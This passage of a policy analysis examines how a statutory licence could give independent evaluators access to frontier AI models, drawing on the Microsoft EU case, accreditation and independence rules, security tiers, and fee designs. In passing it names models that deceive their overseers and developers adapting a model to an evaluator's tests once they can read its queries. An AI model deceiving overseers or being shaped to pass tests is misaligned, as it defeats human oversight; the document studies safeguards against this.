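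The Commission based its case against the May price on two findings. Of 173 protocol technologies without patents, 166 were not innovative, according to Kramler (2012), a Commission official. Other companies, and Microsoft itself, also gave away comparable technology free. Microsoft replied that several firms had already signed licences, and that a price willing buyers accept must be reasonable. The Commission answered that these buyers had little choice, and that none had used a licence to build a server system that competed directly with Microsoft's. Microsoft also argued that a trade secret can be valuable because it was expensive to develop, even if it is not inventive enough for a patent. Microsoft lost on all these points in 2012.

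The court also upheld the Commission's refusal to name a price. Several rates might have been reasonable, and Microsoft was free to choose among them. If the company had wanted a ruling sooner, it could have finished the documentation and committed to a rate. This reasoning is fair to Microsoft, but it didn't help the rivals, who waited more than three years after the deadline for a price the Commission would accept. Evaluators would be in the rivals' position. Under the CREATES Act a buyer can look up the maximum price, and under FIFRA an arbitrator has to name one. A statute that required only "reasonable terms" and gave nobody the power to set them would risk repeating the Microsoft dispute.

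### Daily penalties and a trustee

Penalties did not make Microsoft comply quickly. The €899 million fine covered 488 days, at €2 million a day until May 2007 and about €1.5 million a day after that, while Microsoft's average turnover was about €107 million a day. Microsoft sold about $4.6 billion worth of work group server systems in 2005, or 74% of the market, and its share grew over the next two years. On those figures, delay may have been worth the fines, though that doesn't prove that Microsoft reasoned this way. The Commission had no earlier case to learn from. King & Wood Mallesons report Kroes as saying that this was the first time in fifty years that the Commission had had to fine a company for failing to comply with an antitrust decision.

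The court reduced the penalty to €860 million because of a concession the Commission had made during the litigation. In a letter of June 2005, the Commission had let Microsoft restrict how open-source developers, who publish their source code, distributed products based on some of the protocols. The restriction could last until the court ruled on the original order. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the court said it had taken the concession into account, although it thought the practical effect had probably been marginal.

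The trustee was an independent expert who advised the Commission on whether Microsoft was complying. Microsoft proposed four candidates, and the Commission chose Neil Barrett. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission wanted the trustee to have access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code at Microsoft's expense. In 2007 the court annulled those parts of the order because the Commission could not pass its investigative powers under competition law to an outsider or make Microsoft pay for him. Barrett could still give advice when the Commission asked for it. A legislature that wants a monitor inside an AI company should therefore put the monitor's powers and funding in the statute, since a regulator may not be able to add them later.

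Microsoft argued that the trustee ensured fair prices in any case, because a licensee could ask him to review them. The court disagreed. Before a company signed, the trustee could only give an opinion, which Microsoft could reject if it explained why. After signing, the company could get the price changed, but a firm planning an expensive product needs to know its costs beforehand. Until November 2006, the trustee also lacked the complete documentation he needed to judge a price.

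Rivals did benefit, but late. After the 2008 penalty Microsoft made the information available free, according to King & Wood Mallesons. In a memo that MediaLaws reproduces, the Commission credits its enforcement with a range of products that would otherwise not have reached the market, though it was judging its own work. The best example is probably Samba, a free server program. Its developers got the documentation in December 2007 through a foundation that paid the €10,000. Five years later, and more than eight years after Microsoft's original deadline, they released a version that could manage the accounts on a Windows network.

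A late product can still sell for years, but an evaluator who gets access late may learn only about the flaws of a model the developer has already replaced. Microsoft's rivals were also much richer than most AI evaluators. IBM, Oracle and Sun could afford engineers to inspect the documents and lawyers for a long dispute, and could hope to recover the cost from sales. A royalty on revenue made sense for them, but it would yield nothing from a nonprofit that sells no product. But an evaluator does not take a developer's customers, so the developer has less reason to resist than Microsoft had, though it may still fear that bad results will delay a release or lead to lawsuits.

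Microsoft's rivals also had the advantage of being able to tell when the documentation was wrong, because their software failed to connect. An evaluator that finds nothing dangerous can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the access was incomplete. Somebody would have to check the access itself, for example by comparing the model's answers when the developer's staff and the evaluator ask it the same questions.

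## Deciding who may claim access

A law that compels access must also specify who is entitled to it. Congress could open the right to every evaluator that meets published criteria, have a public body choose evaluators from a list, or let each developer choose from an accredited pool. The choice affects how independent evaluators are, how easily new ones can enter the field, how much work developers face, and how many people handle secrets.

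### Open right, state list or developer's choice

An open right does the most to protect independence, because an evaluator cannot lose access for publishing bad news. It also helps newcomers, who would otherwise have to be chosen before they have a track record. The burden falls mainly on the developer, which cannot predict how many evaluators will claim access and must protect its systems against mistakes by any of them.

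A state list of approved evaluators limits how many can claim access, but it makes them depend on the public body instead of the developer. That is usually an improvement, though an evaluator that finds a serious flaw in a model the regulator has just cleared may not be appointed again for a long time.

Letting developers choose their evaluators creates the least work and is probably the safest option for trade secrets, since a developer will hire people it already trusts. However, evaluators then compete to please the companies they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable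 auditor. A regulator could go further and assign the evaluator.

California has come closest to open eligibility, though without a right of access. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications and methods, and the agency must consider conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an organization. Developers do not have to hire these organizations. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, which would have made lenient certifiers very valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence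 but does not decide the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Vetting evaluators for access to unreleased models would take more work than keeping a register and would probably cost more.

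### Accreditation under the FRONTIER Act

Section 3(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill specifies what the Commerce Department's accreditation rules must cover. Evaluators would have to report who funds them and how they earn revenue, and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. In the plan, applicants would also have to name any subcontractors and give the qualifications of the people doing the work.

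Before accrediting an applicant, the department must find that the applicant has shown that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill does not define independence or set a waiting period for people who have just left a developer, so the department would have to decide both. It would also have to explain how an organisation can be independent of an industry whose members pay its fees.

The department must also find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the evaluator assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. No evaluator could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because only the developer can make a model safe. Even on a generous reading, the standard suits large generalists. A laboratory that studies only the internal workings of models could hardly submit a plan covering a developer's governance and defences against biological misuse. The bill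 lets such a laboratory work as a subcontractor, but under a licence it would need to claim access in its own name. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a better approach, with tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialities.

The department would have to revoke accreditation on any of these grounds:

- The evaluator's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The evaluator departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
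- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it has verified fail to reach an acceptable level of risk.
- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has not met its obligations under section 5.

An evaluator whose verified models prove unsafe can keep its accreditation if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer failed to act. This exception is fair, but it rewards evaluators for reporting every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice. Revocation matters more because the bill protects accredited evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. But a regulator may hesitate to revoke accreditation when there are few evaluators. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 left large companies with four big auditors instead of five, and losing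 one AI evaluator could do more harm.

Section 7 would at least give Congress warning of a shortage. Every year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market's capacity and barriers to entry, assess how independent the evaluators were, and recommend changes. Under a licence, it could also report how many claims evaluators made and how long they waited.

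### How close to the industry an evaluator may be

The European Union has more detailed rules on independence. Under Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. The article leaves unclear whether that earlier work counts for or against the expert.

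*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) criticised the draft for not requiring experts to declare their interests. Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also objected that the draft focused on formal contracts and omitted research funding, free computing and seats on advisory boards. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the EU's food safety agency requires declarations covering the past five years.

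| | Uuk's proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Current ties | None with any provider, including funding, computing and close relatives' interests | Expert must remain independent throughout the appointment |
| Past ties | No restriction until August 2028, then exclusion for a conflict with any provider in the past 12 months | Commission weighs them, with no automatic exclusion |
| Declaration of interests | Compulsory, public and covering three years | Compulsory, but Article 3 does not require publication |
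| Jobs with providers afterwards | Barred for 12 months | No restriction in Article 3 |
| Loss of independence | Commission must end the appointment | Commission may end the appointment |

Judging by Uuk's account of the draft, the Commission added the declaration and the express power to dismiss an expert. It kept the looser approach of weighing ties case by case.

That looser approach is defensible for now, because a strict ban on current ties would disqualify the organisations with the most experience inside frontier companies. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have current agreements with developers, and METR has used large amounts of free computing. Because qualified people are scarce, Uuk would let experts move straight from a developer into evaluation until August 2028, but this covers only past ties. In its early years, a licence would work better if it excluded evaluators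 with recent ties to the company under test and required public disclosure of ties to its rivals. The ban on later jobs could start at once, since it doesn't reduce the number of people who qualify today, although it may put some off applying.

In Europe, a developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. Nothing in Article 3 suspends the tests while the objection is considered. A licence should follow both rules, because developers could otherwise use objections to delay the tests.

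### Security conditions for each depth of access

The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and it can dismiss an expert who lets those arrangements lapse. Section 3(c) of the FRONTIER Act does not list an applicant's own cybersecurity among the required findings, though the department could add it. Neither text sets different conditions for different depths of access.

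Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) provide a basis for doing so in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the study, which drew on 39 experts, some from frontier developers. The study rates how much each type of access contributes to each of several security risks, and lists safeguards for each risk. The table below matches those safeguards to the types of access.

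| What the evaluator can do | Risks rated high | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Getting round the model's safeguards | Hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, review of query patterns, agreed rules for reporting flaws |
| Read the model's internals, including weights | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Secure computing environment that blocks exports, session logs, staff screening, destruction of data afterwards |
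| Change the internals | Tampering, removal of safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Isolated copy for retraining, access limited by clearance, prompt cancellation of logins |
| See training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental exposure | Access only to what the test needs, tools that detect data leaving |
| Reach the computers that run the model | Stolen logins, access that outlasts the test | Minimum privileges, multifactor login, monitoring for unusual activity |

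Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, and queries and test results the least. These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Most of their real examples of harm did not involve evaluators. In the closest case, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody then published it in full on a file-sharing network. The leak is good evidence against giving many outsiders their own copy of the weights, but weaker evidence against letting them work on the developer's machines.

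The security study by Hurel and colleagues borrows the AL1 to AL3 scale from Charnock and colleagues but puts less into the lowest level, moving raw chains of thought from AL1 to AL2. A law that attached safeguards to the labels alone could therefore protect raw chains of thought too lightly.

Some safeguards also conflict with good testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs and reviews of query patterns, which help catch a thief. But a developer that can read the evaluator's queries can learn what the test is looking for and adapt the model to it. Article 2(3) of the European regulation therefore lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logging that would track the Commission's tests. A licence could address both concerns if the accrediting body held the logs and showed them to the developer only when there was evidence of a leak.

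### The developers' case against an open right

The strongest objection to allowing more claimants is that each one adds to the risk of a leak. If each evaluator independently had a 1% chance a year of exposing something serious, the chance of at least one such leak a year would be about 18% with twenty evaluators. Secure rooms on the developer's premises reduce both the likelihood of a leak and the damage from one, because evaluators cannot take files away. Evaluators could still remember research ideas, so they would also need confidentiality duties.

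Developers also fear that evaluators will copy their models. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to OpenAI's models to build its own. An ordinary customer can attempt the same, so an evaluator's account adds little risk unless it includes raw chains of thought or much higher usage limits, and many evaluators would need both. The law could ban evaluators from building imitation models and require them to delete what they collected once the test is over.

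Foreign applicants raise a harder problem, because an intelligence service might find it easier to place someone in a small nonprofit than in OpenAI. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups among the main threats in every category of deliberate attack. The FRONTIER Act's accreditation rules do not mention nationality. Section 4(c) lets a developer impose security rules on its auditor to protect national security. Section 5(e), which covers independent evaluators, mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information, although evaluators would probably see more than an auditor.

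Screening individuals and tracing an evaluator's funding would address the danger more directly than a rule from Congress admitting only American organisations. That rule would exclude the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and possibly Apollo Research, which began in London. It would also miss an American with undisclosed foreign funding. The government would have to run the checks, since a developer could use them to reject its critics.

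Tiered accreditation would reserve the strictest checks for evaluators seeking the deepest access. An evaluator with basic accreditation could query a model remotely with its filters off. An evaluator retraining the model would need screened staff and an isolated copy, and one reading the weights would have to work on the premises. A new organisation could start with queries and qualify for deeper access as it built a record.

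Hosting tests takes up staff time, so the number of simultaneous tests should be limited. If a developer could host two outside teams at a time, each for 20 business days, it could host about 25 tests a year. If ten evaluators each wanted to test three models, they would make 30 claims. The last would wait a year, and by then the developer might well have replaced the model. First come, first served would be a poor rule because of these delays, and because evaluators friendly to the developer could fill the queue. The accrediting body should decide the order, giving priority to serious risks that nobody else has tested.

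### How many evaluators there are

Few organisations are likely to claim access at present. Hurel and colleagues name four independent evaluation organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing. OpenAI's agreements add Transluce and Goodfire, and the Hugging Face investigation adds Redwood Research. These seven are not a full count of evaluators outside government, but the number able to work inside a frontier company is clearly small. The teams that METR and Apollo Research have placed with developers are also small.

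Because these organisations specialise, only two or three may be able to investigate any particular question, such as whether a model deceives its overseers. Demand for them is also growing. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation after this year's hacking incidents. Laws such as Illinois's will add compulsory audits. An evaluator fully booked with paid or invited work may have no staff free to claim access under a licence.

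At first, therefore, only a handful of organisations could use an open right, and most of them already have some access by agreement. This weakens the objection that claimants would overwhelm developers, at least for deep access. Congress should also not expect a licence to produce many more tests in its first years. The early benefit would be that developers could no longer exclude qualified evaluators they disliked. An increase in testing would depend on newcomers, who now have to be invited before they can gain experience. A lower tier of accreditation could give them a way to start.

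## Setting the fee

A new organisation with basic accreditation still could not test a frontier model if the fee exceeded its budget. A fee might include a royalty, which pays an owner for the use of its property, and reimbursement for what the owner spends helping the licensee. Songwriters and patent holders normally receive only a royalty, because they do no work for the licensee. A developer that hosts a test has costs but loses no customers to the evaluator, so it has a much better claim to reimbursement than to a royalty.

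### The price of a song copy

The American licence for cover versions has the best-known statutory rate. According to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025), the rate for 2026 is 13.1 cents per copy or 2.52 cents per minute of playing time, whichever is larger. A band that sells 1,000 copies of a six-minute cover owes the songwriter $151.20.

The board consists of three judges at the Library of Congress. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Recent Announcements* (2026) explains that one must know copyright law well and another economics. Since 2018 the law has required them to set the rates for songs that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed. Before that, they had to balance several policy aims, such as a fair return for songwriters and little disruption to the industry. The judges have to imagine the willing buyer and seller,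 because in the real market nobody needs the songwriter's consent. Each side therefore presents evidence of comparable deals that were freely negotiated.

For AI evaluators, the comparable deals are the access agreements of autumn 2026, under which METR and Transluce pay nothing. An evaluator would argue that the market price is therefore zero. A developer could reply that it charges nothing because it chooses the evaluator, limits the scope and can redact the report, and that it would want money without those rights. That is a fair reply, but a tribunal couldn't get a figure from it, because nobody has yet sold deep access to a frontier model on terms the developer could not control.

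Streaming services pay for songs mainly through a share of their revenue, which rises to 15.35% by 2027 (Loucks, 2025, *CRB Raises 2026 US Mechanical Rates Again*). Natco's royalty to Bayer was also a share, at 7% of net sales. A share works well when nobody knows beforehand how much the licensee will sell, because the payment adjusts with sales.

An evaluator with no sales would owe nothing. If a developer paid an evaluator $500,000 for an assessment, a 7% share would return $35,000 to the developer, making the assessment cheaper. For paid subscriptions, the streaming formula also sets minimum payments per subscriber, so a service can't avoid paying by keeping its revenue low. A drafter could add a minimum for evaluators too, but would then have to choose the amount directly, and the revenue share would no longer determine the fee.

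### Payment rules in Europe

The European Union's crisis licence for patents requires "adequate remuneration", and Article 9 of the regulation has the Commission set both the amount and the deadline for payment. The Commission's original proposal in 2023 capped the payment at 4% of the licensee's gross revenue. The final text has no cap. Recital 32 lists what the Commission should consider instead, and most of the items would favour an evaluator:

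- The licensee's expected gross revenue under the licence would be zero or close to it.
- The price that a reasonable owner and licensee would have agreed is uncertain, for the reasons that would trouble the American judges.
- Public money that helped the owner develop the invention lowers the payment, though frontier developers have relied mostly on private investment.
- Research and development costs that the owner has not yet recovered raise the payment.
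- Humanitarian grounds may also count, where relevant.

A developer would argue that the fee should reflect its unrecovered costs, because training a frontier model is very expensive and the developer may replace the model within months. But a safety test makes those costs harder to recover only if it finds something that puts customers off, and a developer should hardly be able to charge for that. Compulsory drug licences are different because the licensed drug competes with the patent owner's own product, which makes the owner's costs harder to recover.

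The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, comes closer to reimbursement. It mainly concerns data from connected products such as cars and farm machinery. A company that must share data with another business can normally ask for reasonable compensation, including a margin. Under Article 9(4), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, small and medium-sized firms and non-profit research organisations pay no more than the cost of making the data available, unless they are linked to a larger company. Under a similar rule, METR might well qualify for this limit, but an evaluation team inside Accenture would not.

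The Data Act's *Recital 49*, reproduced by DATUREX, limits the charge to costs attributable to the individual request, because the data holder has to maintain the permanent interfaces anyway. Draft European Commission guidelines on calculating compensation, open for comment until 20 February 2026, would also exclude upfront and overhead costs for these protected groups, according to Freshfields' *Data Act essential 3 navigating reasonable compensation for data sharing*. The data holder must explain how it calculated the charge. A licence for AI evaluators should copy that duty, because only the developer knows what a query costs to run.

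The Data Act also lets other laws reduce or abolish the charge. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not provide for a fee when it gives vetted researchers access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. In return, the researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and publish their results free of charge.

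Platforms can still make access expensive where the law is less clear. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023, and its packages for large users reportedly started at $42,000 a month. In July 2024 the European Commission took the preliminary view that X's procedures deterred researchers or left them to pay disproportionately high fees. In December 2025, about two years after opening formal proceedings, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one over researchers' access to public data. If access for AI evaluators is meant to be free, the statute should therefore state this and forbid charges for accounts, security checks or support that would replace the fee.

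### The cost of a test

An evaluator wants to know how often a model misbehaves when it works as an agent. The evaluator writes 500 tasks and runs the model on each one ten times, for 5,000 runs in total. In each run the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000, so the whole test uses 1 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the test |
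|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $12,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $12,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $15,000 |
| GPT-6 Cyber (restricted) | $20 | $100 | $30,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $6,000 |

The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's late November price list and Google Cloud. Input for Fable 5.2 costs $8,000 and output costs $4,000, so each run costs $2.40.

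Evaluators can often pay less. An agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it has recently stored. If 90% of the input qualified, the Fable 5.2 test would cost about $5,000, plus a small charge for storing the text. OpenAI and Google also sell batch processing at half price, with a longer wait for answers. Anthropic's rate card listed the same discount for the previous Fable model. Batches suit single questions better than agents, because an agent needs each answer before it can take its next step.

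These are prices for the ordinary public service, and evaluators usually need other kinds of access. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers to approved security professionals, as for GPT-6 Astra. Google charges the same for its "Cyber Permissive" version of Argon as for the standard one. A statute that let developers charge "the list price" would therefore have to specify which list price applies to a version with its filters off. OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so evaluators can no longer retrain its models as ordinary customers. White-box work has no list price.

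The cost of white-box work has to be estimated. The figures below are assumptions for a test that lasts 20 business days on the developer's premises, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computing | 64 AI chips, running for four weeks at $3 an hour each | $129,000 |
| Developer's staff | 30 working days at $3,000 a day | $90,000 |
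| Workspace and screening | One secure room and checks on a small team | $20,000 |
| Total | | $239,000 |

The total is about twenty times the cost of the query test and depends mostly on the number of chips. If the work needed 256 chips, the total would be about $626,000. This seems to be the right order of magnitude, judging by the only real figure available: the Hugging Face investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing in six days, mainly to analyse transcripts.

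### Four ways to charge

A legislator could make evaluators pay the list price, make them pay only the extra cost of serving them, give them a free allowance, or make developers pay for everything.

| Rule | Evaluator's bill for the query test | Evaluator's bill for white-box work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $12,000 | No list price exists | Includes the developer's profit |
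| Added cost | Perhaps $6,000 at most | About $219,000 | Only the developer knows the cost |
| Free allowance of 5,000 runs | Nothing | Depends on what the allowance covers | Someone must set the limit |
| Developer pays | Nothing | Nothing | Evaluators have no reason to economise |

The $6,000 estimate treats half the list price as an upper limit on the cost of running the model, assuming that developers don't sell batch processing at a loss. That assumption may be wrong, because AI companies sometimes sell below cost to win customers. The white-box figure leaves out the $20,000 for workspace and screening, assuming that the developer needs a permanent facility for all its evaluators, as the Data Act's preamble assumes for permanent interfaces.

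Under the cost ceiling that limits what a car maker can charge a non-profit for data, a month of white-box work would still cost the non-profit $219,000. A small evaluator could not pay that several times a year. The licence's drafters have to find someone else to pay for deep access or accept that only rich organisations will use it.

An allowance is the best of the four options for queries. The evaluator can plan its test without asking for money, and the developer knows the most it will have to provide. The evaluator would pay the extra cost of any queries above the allowance, so it would have a reason not to waste computing. The allowance should apply separately to each model tested. Under an annual total, an evaluator that found something worrying in March would have to ration its work for the rest of the year.

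Developers could reasonably worry that free tests would attract pointless claims. A modest application fee, refunded if the evaluator completed and reported the test, would discourage such claims without affecting how thoroughly evaluators test.

### How a fee per query shrinks the sample

A fee per query, like a usage limit, can keep an evaluator from seeing rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000 and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. At the Fable 5.2 list price, the evaluator's money buys the following.

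| Runs | Cost | Chance of catching the behaviour | Gain from the last 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,400 | 63.2% | 63.2 points |
| 2,000 | $4,800 | 86.5% | 23.3 points |
| 3,000 | $7,200 | 95.0% | 8.5 points |
| 4,000 | $9,600 | 98.2% | 3.2 points |
| 5,000 | $12,000 | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

An evaluator that stops at 1,000 runs saves $9,600 but has a 37% chance of missing the behaviour, compared with 0.7% for the full test. The last 1,000 runs cost as much as the first 1,000 but add only about one percentage point to the chance of detecting the behaviour, so a manager with a fixed budget would probably spend the money on another test.

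From the public's point of view, that may be a mistake. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the model has this behaviour, and missing it would lead to $10 million of harm, the last 1,000 runs would prevent about $11,000 of expected harm for $2,400. But the evaluator pays the $2,400 while others would suffer the harm, so a fee per query gives the evaluator a reason to stop too early. The problem is worse for rarer behaviour. If the model misbehaved once in 10,000 runs, 5,000 runs would catch it only 39% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take about 30,000 runs and cost $72,000.

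An evaluator's chance of catching a behaviour also depends on which runs it cuts to save money. The table assumes that the behaviour is equally likely in every run, but it could depend on the task. If only one of the 500 tasks triggered it, and did so half the time, the average rate would still be 0.1%. Running every task ten times would catch it 99.9% of the time. Running every task twice, for a total of 1,000 runs, would catch it 75% of the time. Running only 100 tasks ten times each would also take 1,000 runs, but would catch it only 20% of the time, because the evaluator would probably have dropped the task that triggers it.

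Charging by the token also gives evaluators a financial reason to lower the model's reasoning effort, because reasoning counts as output. An evaluator who did this would measure a weaker model than a determined attacker would use. Doubling the output of each run to 40,000 tokens would add $4,000 to the Fable 5.2 test.

A flat fee avoids most of this. Once an evaluator has paid $5,000 for access to a model, further queries are free, so it can continue until the results are clear or it reaches the usage limit. The fee still excludes evaluators who cannot afford it, and the developer bears the cost of heavy use. A free allowance large enough to detect rare behaviour would remove the barrier to entry without increasing the developer's cost from heavy use. If Congress wanted a 95% chance of detecting behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, the allowance should be at least 3,000 runs for each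 model and each kind of test.

### A fixed tariff or a tribunal

A tariff written into the law is quick and cheap to apply, since an evaluator can look up the price before it asks for access, but inflation can erode a fixed fee. Missing Link Music's *Breaking the Ice* reports that the American rate for a song copy stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022. Consumer prices rose by about 45% over those years, so the payment lost almost a third of its value. Castle's *2025 mechanical rates announced by Copyright Royalty Board* recalls that the rate rose to 12 cents after songwriters protested. The board's judges now adjust it for inflation by multiplying 12 cents by the ratio of the latest consumer price index to the index of late 2022, which gave 12 × 324.800 ÷ 298.012, or 13.1 cents, for 2026.

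AI prices move much faster, and in both directions. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026), three weeks after its release (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). If a regulator had fixed the fee at Luna's launch price, evaluators would have been paying five times as much as ordinary customers within a month. Google's price for Argon doubled on 1 December, when a promotion ended. A general price index would not have tracked either change.

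Developers may also stop charging by the token. CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should compare prices per completed task. A tariff set in tokens would be hard to apply to a service that charged by the task. Charging per completed task would also suit evaluators badly, because many of their tests are designed to see whether the model fails or refuses.

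A tribunal can look at the facts of each case, but this takes time. In the United States, for example, judges set the rates that streaming services paid for songs between 2018 and 2022. An appeals court set aside their first decision in 2020, and they did not publish the final one until August 2023, after the period had ended. The services then had to recalculate years of payments. The judges have already begun work on the rates for 2028 to 2032, and written statements on the disputed parts were due on 5 October 2026, according to Interspace Music's *7 Digital Music Platforms That Put Artists Back in Charge*.

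That schedule would be useless for a model that the developer replaces after four months, though it may suit songs, whose copyright lasts for decades. A hearing would also cost too much for ordinary queries, because ten hours with two lawyers at $600 an hour each would cost $12,000, the full price of the test. Large developers could afford hearings that most evaluators could not, so they would win many disputes just by being willing to go to a hearing.

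A tribunal can correct a bad bargain, which a fixed tariff can't. It can order the developer to disclose its costs in confidence and reject claims for unnecessary staff time. In March 2022 the American judges rejected a settlement between publishers and record companies that would have kept the song rate at 9.1 cents, and the parties then agreed on 12 cents.

The two methods fit different kinds of access. For queries beyond the free allowance, the law could set the fee at half the developer's own list price on the day of the test. The fee would then follow price changes without a hearing, and it would be hard to manipulate, since a developer would have to raise its price for all customers to overcharge a few evaluators. For an unreleased model, which has no list price, the accrediting body could name the most similar public model and use its price instead. White-box work varies too much for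 a formula, and the sums are large enough to justify a short hearing before someone who understands computing costs.

The hearing on the fee should not delay the evaluator's test. American pesticide law already lets a newcomer use a rival's data before an arbitrator has settled the price. Similarly, if the Commission discovers a patent owner late under the EU's crisis licence, it can add that owner's patent to the licence, retroactively where appropriate, and set the payment then. According to Recital 30, the aim is to avoid recalling or destroying products that people need. Under the same regulation, if a patent application fails after the licensee has paid to use the invention, the owner must refund the money.

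A licence for evaluators could combine these rules. The developer would open access at once, and the evaluator would pay a small provisional amount, which would also be the most it could owe. If the tribunal later awarded the developer more, a public fund would pay the difference. The evaluator would then have less reason to contest an inflated claim, so the fund would need the right to contest it.

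### Whether a default rate improves bargaining

A statutory rate can affect deals even when nobody uses the licence. In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, the legal scholar Kristelia García proposes to use this effect in the market for AI training data. An AI company could sign an exclusive deal with a publisher for a limited time, say six months, after which any other AI company could license the same material at a statutory rate. García would make that rate what economists call a penalty default, somewhat less attractive than an efficient private deal, so that the two sides would prefer to negotiate.

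The argument is partly right for evaluators. Without a licence, an evaluator that rejects a developer's terms can't test the model, so it will accept a short test and wide redactions. With a licence, it could reject those terms and still run 5,000 queries on a fixed version of the model. The developer would have to offer something better than that to reach an agreement.

The statutory licence strengthens an evaluator's hand in negotiations with a developer only if the evaluator can afford the statutory fee. If the fee for white-box access were $239,000, a non-profit with $50,000 to spend would be in no better position than it was without the licence, and the developer would know that. A low fee therefore also helps evaluators that negotiate their own terms and never pay it.

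The experience with songs suggests that a statutory rate shapes private deals, though not always to the benefit of the person the law is meant to protect, because it becomes the best price the weaker side can hope for. Many American record contracts pay performers who write their own songs only three quarters of the statutory rate. The record company never has to pay more than the full rate, because it could use the licence instead, and it can often bargain for less.

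A more serious problem with the analogy is that a songwriter and a record company bargain over their own money, while an evaluator and a developer would also be bargaining over what the public gets to know. Under a penalty default, the developer might offer deeper access, free computing and a long engagement in exchange for the evaluator giving up its right to publish without the developer's permission. Both might prefer that deal to the statutory terms, but the public would be worse off. Congress could prevent such trades by making the basic right to publish impossible to waive, while letting the two sides negotiate over cost, timing and depth of access.

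It is also unclear how much a default rate would add to the existing pressure on developers. Anthropic and OpenAI widened access in autumn 2026 without any statutory rate, after a summer of hacking incidents and while a bill was before Congress. Perhaps they expected a law and wanted to shape it, or perhaps they would have widened access anyway. The agreements are a few months old, and nobody has seen what happens to one after a very damaging report. The main argument for a default rate is that an evaluator who could fall back on the statutory licence could publish such a report and still test the next model.

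### Who should pay

An evaluator that pays for its access is as independent of the provider as any other customer. Nobody can suggest that it softened a report in return for $400,000 of free computing. For this reason, Uuk's proposal for European experts would count free computing as a tie to a provider.

However, the effect of free access on an evaluator's independence depends on whether the developer can withdraw it. A developer that donates computing can stop after a harsh report, so the donation may do a lot of harm to independence. Free access under a statute should do little harm, because the developer cannot withdraw it and the evaluator owes the developer no gratitude.

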